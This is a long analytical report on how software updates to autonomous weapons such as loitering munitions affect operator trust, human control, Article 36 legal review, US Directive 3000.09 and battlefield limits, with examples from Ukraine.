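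Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI, which had been right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. The team did better if the new AI made its mistakes on the kinds of object that the old one had also got wrong. But if it made them on objects where participants had learned to trust the AI, the team did worse than it had with the less accurate one.

Some invented arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let a correct acceptance earn 4 points, a wrong one lose 16, and an object that the person checks by hand earn nothing. In 100 objects the old AI makes 20 errors, and an experienced user knows where they are. The user accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 points. The new AI makes only 15 errors:

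- If all 15 are among the old 20, the user can carry on as before and still earn 320, or 340 after noticing the five cases that have become safe.
- If all 15 are among the 80 that the user trusts, the user earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 points.

When an update introduces an error where the user trusts the system, the user is immediately 20 points worse off, losing 16 instead of gaining 4. If it fixes an error instead, the user gains nothing until they notice the fix and stop checking by hand. An update can therefore do harm on the first day, while some of its benefit comes only after users relearn when to trust the system.

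Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. The rest, which the new model gets wrong, are the negative flips that testers count. When they retrained models on data about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They could improve compatibility by penalising new errors, but this sometimes reduced accuracy.

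The participants in the game were not soldiers, and the AI's errors followed a simpler pattern than a real model's. Participants also learned quickly whether they had been right. An operator whose munition has destroyed itself and its target may wait weeks to find out, or never find out, so relearning could be much slower than in the experiment.

Later work supports the general idea but complicates it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues argued that a slightly less accurate but more predictable model can produce better team results, though they showed this through calculations on real datasets, not by watching people relearn. In *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that changing an AI's explanations for its recommendations affected how much people said they trusted it, but not how often they followed its advice. An armed force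 that surveys its operators' trust after an update could therefore learn little about how they will act.

### A little knowledge of AI

How far people defer to a machine also depends on what they know about such machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers varied the task's difficulty and how competent they said the adviser was.

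People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Deference also varied with people's trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This result suggests that an armed force that prepares its crews with a short introductory course might move them from scepticism to overconfidence. That is an extrapolation, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers compared people with different backgrounds instead of training them. A person can also know a lot about AI in general without knowing that version 1.5 of a particular munition confuses harbour radars with military ones. Patriot crews knew a great deal about their weapon, but much of what they had learned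 encouraged them to trust it.

### Measuring how much the operator adds

Even a well-prepared operator may have little effect on what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures the human's contribution as the share of variation in outcomes that would remain unexplained if one knew everything the machine had detected and recommended.

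The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a fair coin and close to 0 for something nearly certain. If Z is the final action and Y is what the machine contributes, the human share is

**H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

The share is the uncertainty about the person's action when the machine's output is known, divided by the uncertainty when it is not. It is 0 if the person always does what the machine recommends and 1 if the machine's output does not help predict what the person will do.

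In a hypothetical example, a ground station sorts radar signals and recommends "attack" for half of them and "hold" for the rest. The operator has the final say and reverses all the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. With early software, 20% of recommendations of each kind are wrong. Half of all signals still end in an attack, so the entropy of the final decision, H(Z), is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is h(0.20) ≈ 0.72 bits, so the human share is 72%. If an update cuts the error rate to 5%, the remaining uncertainty falls to h(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits and the human share to 29%. At a 1% error rate, the share is 8%.

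The example munition gives its operator less than this, because a veto can stop an attack but not start one. The table compares the two arrangements, again assuming the machine proposes an attack for half the signals.

| Share of recommendations the operator reverses | Human share with the final say both ways | Human share with a veto only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 37% |
| 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |

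(In the last column the operator reverses that share of the proposed attacks and can do nothing about the signals that the munition ignores.)

The operator in this example never makes a mistake, but the share still falls because there is less to correct. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, so policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. In their later laboratory study, *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), the model predicted quite well how much people actually contributed, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better than they were.

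A low share does not prove that control has been lost, however. The calculation covers only the person who reacts to the recommendation, and leaves out the commander who chose an area without civilian radars. On Wood's account, most of the control lies in that choice. An average over thousands of signals can also hide a single veto that saves a hospital. A high share can mislead too, since an operator who tossed a coin for every signal would score 100% and be dangerous.

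The model also assumes full knowledge of both human and machine, and a stationary system, meaning one whose probabilities stay the same over time. An update breaks the second assumption, so analysts cannot rely on the share for version 1.0 when assessing version 1.5 and would have to estimate it again. The share is most useful as a warning sign. If it drops from 37% to 4% over a year, the armed force should stop describing the operator as the main safeguard until it finds out whether the operator has less to correct or has stopped correcting.

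### Asking operators to predict the new version

Commanders are the natural people to organise such checks. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes them responsible for training units and overseeing updates, and describes operators as having, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. It also lists authorising updates among the operators' tasks, and giving them that task makes sense only if they know what an update does.

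Asking operators whether they understand the new version is easy but not very informative. Hawley warns that people unfamiliar with new functions "don't know what they don't know". A better method is to show operators recorded encounters and ask them to predict what the munition will do before they see its response.

The choice of recordings matters more than their number. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of 10,000 radar images, the update changed the answer on only 500. An operator who knew version 1.0 perfectly but had never heard of the update would therefore predict version 1.5 correctly on 95% of randomly chosen images, yet be wrong about every image where the update changed the answer.

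Testers should therefore draw many of the questions from the 500 changed cases, and mix in unchanged ones so that "the opposite of last time" is not always the right answer. They should report the two scores separately. Someone who gets 19 of 20 unchanged cases right but only 3 of 20 changed ones still expects the weapon to behave like version 1.0. Someone guessing would get about 10 of 20 right and has only a 2% chance of getting at least 15, so 15 is a reasonable minimum for the changed cases. The armed force may want a higher minimum for false attacks on civilian radars.

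A few questions should cover procedures as well as targets. In April 2003, for example, a useful question would have been "What happens if you set the launcher to ready now?"

More training will not always help operators pass this check, because the changed cases may have nothing in common that a person could learn. If version 1.5's new errors all involve harbour radars, an instructor can explain that in a minute. If the errors are scattered over the data with no visible pattern, even diligent operators will fail. The result is still useful because it shows that the armed force cannot count on operators to catch those errors. The force can then ask the developers for a more compatible version or give operators other information, such as a map of known civilian radars.

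### Counting vetoes and planting errors

Armed forces can also log how often operators use the veto. This count is easy to collect but can be misread. In the earlier example, operators vetoed three of version 1.0's four wrong attacks but neither of version 1.1's two. The number of logged vetoes would fall from three to none, just as it would if version 1.1 made no mistakes.

To tell these apart, someone has to establish afterwards which alerts were wrong. They should then track the share of wrong alerts that operators stopped, which falls from 75% to zero. They should also count vetoes of correct alerts, because people can trust a machine too little. Ding recounts how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did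 not show the rate of change in altitude, so they had to work it out from successive readings. More human intervention helps only if the humans are right more often than the machine when they step in.

Real errors are rare and hard to confirm, so trainers can plant some. Airports do this with X-ray operators by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. For the example munition, trainers would run the current software in a simulator and include encounters in which it is known to target a civilian radar. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and planted errors are one way to supply them. Trainers should plant errors only in the simulator, because an operator in combat who suspected a drill might hesitate over a real alert.

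Even if an operator stops every planted error, testers need 29 errors to be 95% confident that the operator misses fewer than one in ten (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The errors must also be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. With one planted error in every 50 alerts, the test takes 1,450 alerts. At 30 seconds per alert, that is about 12 hours of simulator time per operator, and if the software were updated monthly, each operator would have to repeat the test every month.

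Few units could give every operator the long test after every update. They could pool the results of several operators, but the group figure may hide one person who misses everything. Or they could reserve the long test for updates that change many answers and use a short prediction quiz for the rest. The number of changed answers also affects how much retraining a unit should complete before it uses a new release. A unit that rotates its people as quickly as Hawley describes would need to test and train newcomers even if the software stayed the same.

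### Dividing 30 seconds among six munitions

All these checks assume the operator has time to use what they know. If six of the example munitions need a decision at once, the 30-second veto window leaves the operator 5 seconds for each, which is less than even Hawley's figure for the Tornado crew.

An operator would probably not divide the time equally. At the earlier figure of 12 seconds per check, the operator can finish two checks, and the other four munitions attack unchecked. Checking all six simultaneous alerts would take three operators, or one operator with a 72-second window. A clearer display that cut the check to 10 seconds would let each operator handle three alerts.

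The danger depends on how often alerts coincide. An air-defence network that detects an attack may turn on several radars at once, so alerts would tend to come together when the operator is busiest. If each of the six munitions instead found one radar at a random moment in its 20-minute search, one operator would nearly always cope. Three alerts would overload the operator only if they all arrived within about 6 seconds of each other, which would happen in fewer than 2 in 1,000 such launches. Trainers should therefore time operators handling bunched alerts on the new version with its actual display, rather than multiply the time taken to handle a single alert in calm conditions.

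The armed force also has to decide what the munitions should do when nobody gets to an alert. If an update made them wait for approval, the same overloaded operator would leave four radars unattacked. That could leave aircraft in danger from those radars, but the munitions would no longer destroy a civilian radar just because the operator missed an alert.

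## Deciding when an update needs a new legal review

Lawyers reviewed version 1.0 of the example munition, but version 1.5 can pass every test, and its operators every quiz, before any lawyer has looked at it. Whether the lawyers' conclusion still covers version 1.5 depends on a 1977 treaty, written long before weapons received monthly updates, and on national rules that many governments do not publish.

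### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review, chooses the procedure and does not have to publish the result.

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China and Britain. Article 36 does not bind the United States, India, Israel or Turkey, which are not parties. Israel makes the Harpy, and Turkey makes the Kargu-2. The United States is not bound, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy. The ICRC argues that every state needs such reviews, because a state that never checks its new weapons cannot be sure of using them lawfully.

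The Protocol does not define "new". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a weapon is new if it is new to the state that intends to use it, even if other armies have had it for years. This settles whether a second-hand missile is new, but not whether an old missile with new software is. If every software release counted as new because somebody developed it and the armed force adopted it, even correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen would produce a new weapon, and the word "new" would exclude almost nothing. Treating a munition with the same airframe and warhead as the same weapon is reasonable if the legal question is what the warhead does to people, but not if it is which targets the software will select.

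An update seems to need a new legal review when the reasons for the first approval no longer hold. Suppose the lawyers approved version 1.0 because it attacks only air-defence radars, searches 20 km² for 20 minutes, and gives a trained operator 30 seconds to veto an attack. If an update makes any of these statements false, the state has not determined whether the weapon it now has is lawful. This test works only if the lawyers recorded their reasons as well as their conclusion, because later reviewers have to check the update against those reasons.

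The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews is stricter. It calls for a review of existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, and of weapons modified after passing a review. It sets no minimum size of change for the second category. The guide is advice, though, and states are free to read Article 36 more narrowly.

### Who approves changes in the United States

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 text was still in force in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September,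 and it is unclear whether a new text has taken effect, so anyone relying on the rules below should check first.

Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship by striking incoming objects, so Phalanx would probably not need this approval. The example munition would need it because it searches for targets.

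A modified version needs the whole senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those of the approved weapon. The difference must also take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Much therefore depends on how officials worded that approval. A retrained model may stay indefinitely within the scope of an approval for "attacks on air-defence radars", but it probably won't stay within one for "attacks on these six types of radar, inland, with the model tested in March".

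The wording rightly compares the modified version with the previously approved weapon. Read literally, it doesn't allow a long series of changes to be excused by comparing each with the one before. But it doesn't specify how much change is "substantial". A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but it does so when a military service or defence agency asks.

Just Security points to a different gap, involving weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. A change of orders could then make such a weapon autonomous without any update, though the directive forbids commanders to do this without approval.

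### Testing, learning and legal review under the directive

After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure it has not degraded "critical safety features". Pentagon testers must also look for new operating states. For the munition, these states might be searching, alerting the operator, waiting out the 30 seconds, diving and breaking off. If an update adds a state for when the radio link is lost, the test office, DOT&E, can require tests of that state. If the update lets the munition go straight from searching to diving, DOT&E may require operational tests of the whole system.

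These rules suit hand-written software better than trained models. Retraining changes which signals move the munition from searching to alerting, and it could double the number of false attacks without adding a state or a new route between states. The general duty to test "any further changes" still applies, but someone has to decide that distinguishing a harbour radar from a military one is a critical safety feature.

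The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in the field. Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and before fielding, the senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. Testers must also confirm that AI-enabled weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The Pentagon treats fast updates as a safety measure here because engineers can use them to correct bad behaviour. If the munition adjusted its own model between flights, the directive could be read either as requiring tests after each adjustment, as for any further change, or as allowing the adjustments because the officials had already approved a weapon that learns.

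Legal review has a lower threshold than senior approval. The military services must ensure that lawyers review any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous weapon, without the qualifier "substantially". On its face, this means that a change too small to need senior approval still needs legal review. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but as worded the waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

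It is hard to know how this works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision had turned a vague process into a clear procedure, but that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks of these weapons. Even so, few governments have published anything as specific.

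The June memorandum also requires that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a manufacturer from installing version 1.6 overnight. But an official could approve the release without consulting a lawyer, so the rule does not replace a legal review.

### Sweden, France and China

Sweden's 2007 ordinance on weapons reviews is broader than the American rule on senior approval. It requires military agencies to report projects to modify weapons, as well as projects for new ones, to a standing delegation that examines them under international law.

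France and China have said more about weapons that change themselves. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, though it accepted more limited autonomy under military command. China told the expert group in 2022 that unacceptable autonomous weapons have five characteristics. One is "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. China seems to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which would exclude almost every weapon from the category.

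Neither position settles whether a munition retrained in a factory every month needs a new legal review each time. The Swedish rule would require one if the authorities treat retraining as a modification. The American rule would require a legal review on the same condition, but senior officials would have to review the munition only if the retrained version were substantially different.

### What should trigger a full review

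Suppose the munition gets twelve updates in a year, each of which widens its search area by 4%, and five also change the trained model or the target data. The number of full reviews depends heavily on what triggers one.

| Trigger for a full review | Reviews in the year | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 12 | No release, though hurried reviewers may overlook a good deal |
| Area more than 5% above the previous version | 0 | The growth from 20 to 32 km² |
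| Area more than 5% above the last version reviewed | 6 | Anything other than area, such as a new kind of error |
| Any change to the model or target data | 5 | The wider area, and changes to the veto or the operator's screen |
| A fixed date once a year | 1 | Eleven versions that crews use in the meantime |

If every update is reviewed, nobody has to guess beforehand which ones matter. But an armed force with 40 such weapons would face 480 reviews a year, nearly two every working day, and its lawyers would soon be signing the developers' summaries without checking them. Some reviews could be short, however, because Article 36 sets no minimum time for a determination. A lawyer and an engineer could spend an hour checking whether the recorded reasons for the last approval still hold, and send the update for full review if they don't.

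A "significant change" test saves that hour and lets lawyers spend their time where it seems most useful. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what is significant, often the team that wants to release the update. For trained models, the size of a change is a poor guide to its legal importance. The version that made 40% fewer errors but twice as many false attacks would look like a modest improvement in a summary of its accuracy.

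Requiring a new legal review whenever an update changes target selection comes closest to the rule of distinction. The reviewer asks whether the update could make the weapon attack something it would not have attacked before. Retraining nearly always could, and so could adding a new radar signature. If analysts load new signatures before every mission, every mission would need a legal review. The armed force could avoid this by approving a class of targets and a method for adding to it. Another air-defence radar would then need only a check by analysts, while the first communications mast would need a legal review because it falls outside the approved class. This trigger would still miss a ground station update that lets one operator supervise three munitions, because the update doesn't change target selection.

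When legal reviews follow a fixed calendar, developers can't avoid them by describing a change as minor. Scheduled reviews also catch changes outside the software, such as the state joining a new treaty or crews starting to fly the munition along a coast. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the June memorandum puts Directive 3000.09 on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, but that cycle covers the policy, not the weapons approved under it. A yearly review alone is too slow for monthly updates, since the munition's search area would be 60% larger before a lawyer saw it.

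The best arrangement is probably a short check of every release, with a full review whenever the recorded reasons no longer hold, and a yearly review in case the short checks miss something.

### Comparing with the reviewed version

A significance test is easy to defeat by splitting a change into smaller updates. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the developers want to extend the search area from 20 to 24 km², an increase of 20%. The extension needs a review if it is released as a single update. Four successive updates of about 4.7% each reach the same 24 km² without a review if reviewers compare each version only with its predecessor. Developers who release small changes often, which is generally good engineering practice, will stay below the threshold without trying to avoid review.

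Comparing each update with the last reviewed version prevents this. With steps of 4%, version 1.1 is 4% above version 1.0 and passes. Version 1.2 is 8.2% above version 1.0 (1.04² = 1.0816) and goes to review. If the lawyers approve it, version 1.2 becomes the new baseline and the next review comes at version 1.4. Regulators already use this method for medical devices. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to compare each software change with the most recently cleared version of the device, so that small changes count together.

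Changes can also be split across features or companies. If one update widens the search area by 4% and lengthens the search by 4%, neither increase reaches 5%, but area multiplied by time rises by 8.2%. One company may change the munition while another changes the ground station, and each may truthfully report a minor change. Some office has to compare the whole weapon, including its operators' workload, with what the lawyers approved.

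Versions of a trained model have to be compared case by case. A model that stops making errors on weather radars in March and starts making them on harbour radars in April may have the same average accuracy as version 1.0, but it poses a new risk to harbours. Matching averages therefore don't show that the model is back where it started, as they would for an area that grows by 4% and later shrinks again.

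Each approval resets the baseline, so six reviews could each accept another 8% without anyone considering the combined 60%. Each review file should therefore also include the total change from version 1.0.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Lawyers could avoid many repeat reviews by approving some future changes in advance. A 2022 law allows the FDA to do this for medical devices by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. For an AI-enabled device, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the normal rules, and the device must keep its intended use.

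Under United Nations Regulation No. 156, by contrast, which has applied to vehicle software since 2021, an authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must assess and record whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. An identification number links the software to that approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

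A plan for the example munition might allow new versions without a full review as long as:

- they attack only air-defence radars of types on an approved list;
- the search stays within 21 km² and 20 minutes, and the operator keeps at least 30 seconds to veto;
- false attacks do not increase for any type of civilian radar in a test set that the developers have never seen;
- operators pass a check on the cases where the new version behaves differently.

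The directive already allows something like this, since a weapon still covered by a previous approval needs no new senior review. A written plan would make the limits of that approval much clearer. Version numbers tied to approvals and the ability to restore the old version should transfer easily to weapons.

Other parts of the FDA's approach transfer badly to weapons. The FDA is separate from the companies it regulates and can refuse their applications, whereas a state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Hospitals can often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a munition destroys itself and may destroy the evidence of whether it hit the right target. Medical software doesn't have to deal with patients trying to deceive it, but an enemy may well disguise a radar. Proportionality cannot be reduced to a range of permitted values, because it depends on who is near a particular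 radar on a particular day. A plan can therefore cover the properties of the weapon but cannot replace the commander's judgment about an attack. If lawyers draft the plan too broadly, they will have approved versions that nobody has thought of yet.

### When a review delays a fix

Officers object that delaying an update for review can also get people killed. If version 1.0 sometimes attacks weather radars and engineers have a correction, technicians remain at risk for every week that lawyers spend reviewing it. If the enemy has changed its radars, pilots are in danger until the munition can recognise the new ones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The remark was about weapons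 against drones, but the same impatience would apply to legal reviews of software.

The objection is much stronger against slow reviews than against frequent ones, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the munitions produce 200 alerts a month. A good update prevents one wrongful strike per 100 alerts, and a bad one causes one more per 100 and stays in use for six months before anyone notices. If testing and legal review together take a month and catch every bad update, delaying a good update allows 2 wrongful strikes it would have prevented, and stopping a bad one prevents 12. The month's delay is then worthwhile if more than one update in seven is bad. If the same checks took a day, they would be worthwhile even if only about one update in 180 were bad. Real checks will miss some bad updates, so the share of bad updates would have to be higher in both cases to justify the delay.

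Lawyers can also prepare for urgent fixes by approving in advance updates that only remove targets or shrink the search area, since these rarely raise new legal problems. Testers would still need to check such updates, because they can endanger soldiers if the munition now ignores a radar that is guiding missiles at their aircraft. Legal review is not always the cause of a delay. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, the day after a missile killed 28 American soldiers there. Army officials attributed the delay to arranging transport in wartime.

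Haste carries risks for the armed force itself. In a letter about the 90-day rewrite of the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause an incident that could lead allies to restrict US bases or overflight.

Some fixes will still be too urgent for even a one-day review. An armed force could release these at once and set a deadline for the review, say two weeks later. If the lawyers have not approved the new version by then, units would go back to the last reviewed version, or stop using the munition if the fault in that version is dangerous. Without a deadline, emergency releases could easily become the normal way to update the weapon.

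## Limiting use in the field while the software keeps changing

After lawyers approve a new version, or an emergency release goes out before they approve it, a commander has to decide where and for how long to use it. In a fast war, the next version may arrive before commanders know much about the current one. Some of the limits they set hold for any version of the software, but an update can change others.

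### How fast drone software changes in Ukraine

Nobody seems to have published an average interval between software updates for drones in Ukraine, but weeks would be a reasonable guess. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that tactical lessons about drones, AI and jamming can become outdated within weeks. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its model, and then upgrades all the stations remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Zvook carries no weapon, so a bad update would cause missed or false alarms rather than a wrongful strike.

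Drone software can probably change at a similar pace. CSIS, which interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly. They retrain often because both armies use decoys and camouflage. Models also need adapting to new surroundings, and in June 2025 people still had to do this, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

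Private companies appear to send most of the updates. Many sell autonomy as a module that fits many kinds of drone. It consists of a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. The companies learn from pilots' complaints and from their own combat recordings, and Ukraine's defence ministry lets vetted developers train models on its data. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military institutions were built around hardware and never planned for a weapon that gains major new abilities a week after delivery. The example munition's monthly updates are not especially frequent by Ukrainian standards.

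### What drones now do without a pilot

The best-documented autonomous function is the final approach to the target. In one system its makers demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and the onboard computer tracks the truck and steers the drone. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* puts this phase at the last several hundred metres. Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can still hit its target after losing its radio link. Because a person has selected the target, final guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

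CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews with people who build and fly the drones, not from a controlled comparison. A large gain is still believable, because pilots often lose contact with their drones just before impact.

There is less evidence of drones selecting their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts believe its operators programmed it to fly to the station and choose a final target there by itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone's developers had reportedly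 trained it to recognise propane tanks, but that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

The drones in this attack had no antennas for contacting an operator, and the experts say that code on the drone's computer showed what it had been trained to attack. The computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, is weak evidence on its own, since CSIS found the same type in a German reconnaissance drone whose maker keeps people in charge of decisions. The evidence overall is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian investigators. If they are right, the operators had limited where the drone would choose a target, but three people died because it flew badly.

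Other accounts are harder to assess. A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claims that in a test in mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications and then found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said that the Bumblebee drone can pick out a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, predicted that Ukraine could have thousands of computer-guided autonomous systems by the end of 2026, but the deputy defence minister said only that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the technology in some devices.

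A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current state "task-level autonomy". That still seems to describe most drones fairly, though Ukraine and Russia are both testing more autonomous ones. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting in the war within a few years.

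### Loitering munitions before and after 2023

The 2023 study of loitering munitions by Bode and Watts gives a baseline for these changes. It covers 24 systems, which had buyers in at least 16 states. The researchers used public sources to record each system's technical details, development history and automated functions, and published these records separately in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). They also compared parts that the systems have in common, such as sensors and warheads, and examined how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

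The weapons became much lighter after the early radar-hunters, and their sensors and targets changed. The original Harpy weighs about 130 kg, while the Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, weighs 40 kg and has cameras as well as a radar seeker. Newer types often weigh around 10 kg, and their makers design them to find tanks, trucks and artillery positions.

In 2023 they found references to AI in only two of the 24 systems, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, only about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Russian Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. It also reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone said to select its own targets, and that Russia unveiled another,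 the Geran-4, in 2026.

The evidence that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya now looks weaker. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the UN panel had nothing to corroborate its claim. An engineer who worked on the weapon told CEPA's author that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision.

A catalogue organised by model is also becoming less informative. Khomenko describes in *Ukraine's New UB60D Drone Can Lock Onto Targets Without Pilot Input* how a manufacturer added automatic final guidance to a drone it already sold. Two drones with the same name may therefore have quite different abilities. Researchers who repeated the study today would need to record software versions, which manufacturers have little reason to publish.

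### Which limits an update can change

Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on a weapon's targets, tasks, area, duration and effects, along with ways to deactivate it. A commander needs to know what enforces each limit. The table uses more invented facts about the example munition: it flies at 100 km/h, carries fuel for 25 minutes and has a seeker that receives only radar signals.

| Limit | What normally enforces it | What an update could change | What holds with any software |
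|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | The trained model and target data | Which radars it attacks | The seeker cannot detect anything except radar signals |
| Area | A boundary in the software | The boundary, or what happens if the munition loses its position | Fuel, but very loosely |
| Duration | A clock in the software | The 20 minutes | Fuel runs out after 25 minutes |
| Number of attacks | The single warhead | Nothing | The single warhead |
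| Switching off | A radio command to the software | Whether and when the munition obeys | A separate receiver that disarms the warhead, if the radio link works |

Fuel limits the munition's flight time well but is a poor limit on the area it can reach. In 25 minutes the munition can fly about 42 km, so without the software boundary it could reach any point in a circle of roughly 5,500 km², more than 270 times the 20 km² that the commander approved.

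A separate lock, such as a small circuit with its own clock and position receiver, would limit the area much more tightly by letting the warhead arm only inside the approved area and during the approved time. If engineers can change the circuit only by opening the munition, a faulty or hurried software update cannot widen the limit. But enemies can jam satellite navigation or fake its signals, so the lock should keep the warhead unarmed whenever the position reading is doubtful. This will prevent some lawful attacks, and a munition that doesn't explode can still hurt someone when it falls.

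Some locks only control who can use a weapon. The VGI-9, a targeting system that many Ukrainian drones carry, requires a PIN before each mission. The PIN stops enemies from using a captured drone's targeting functions, but does not restrict what an operator with the PIN can attack.

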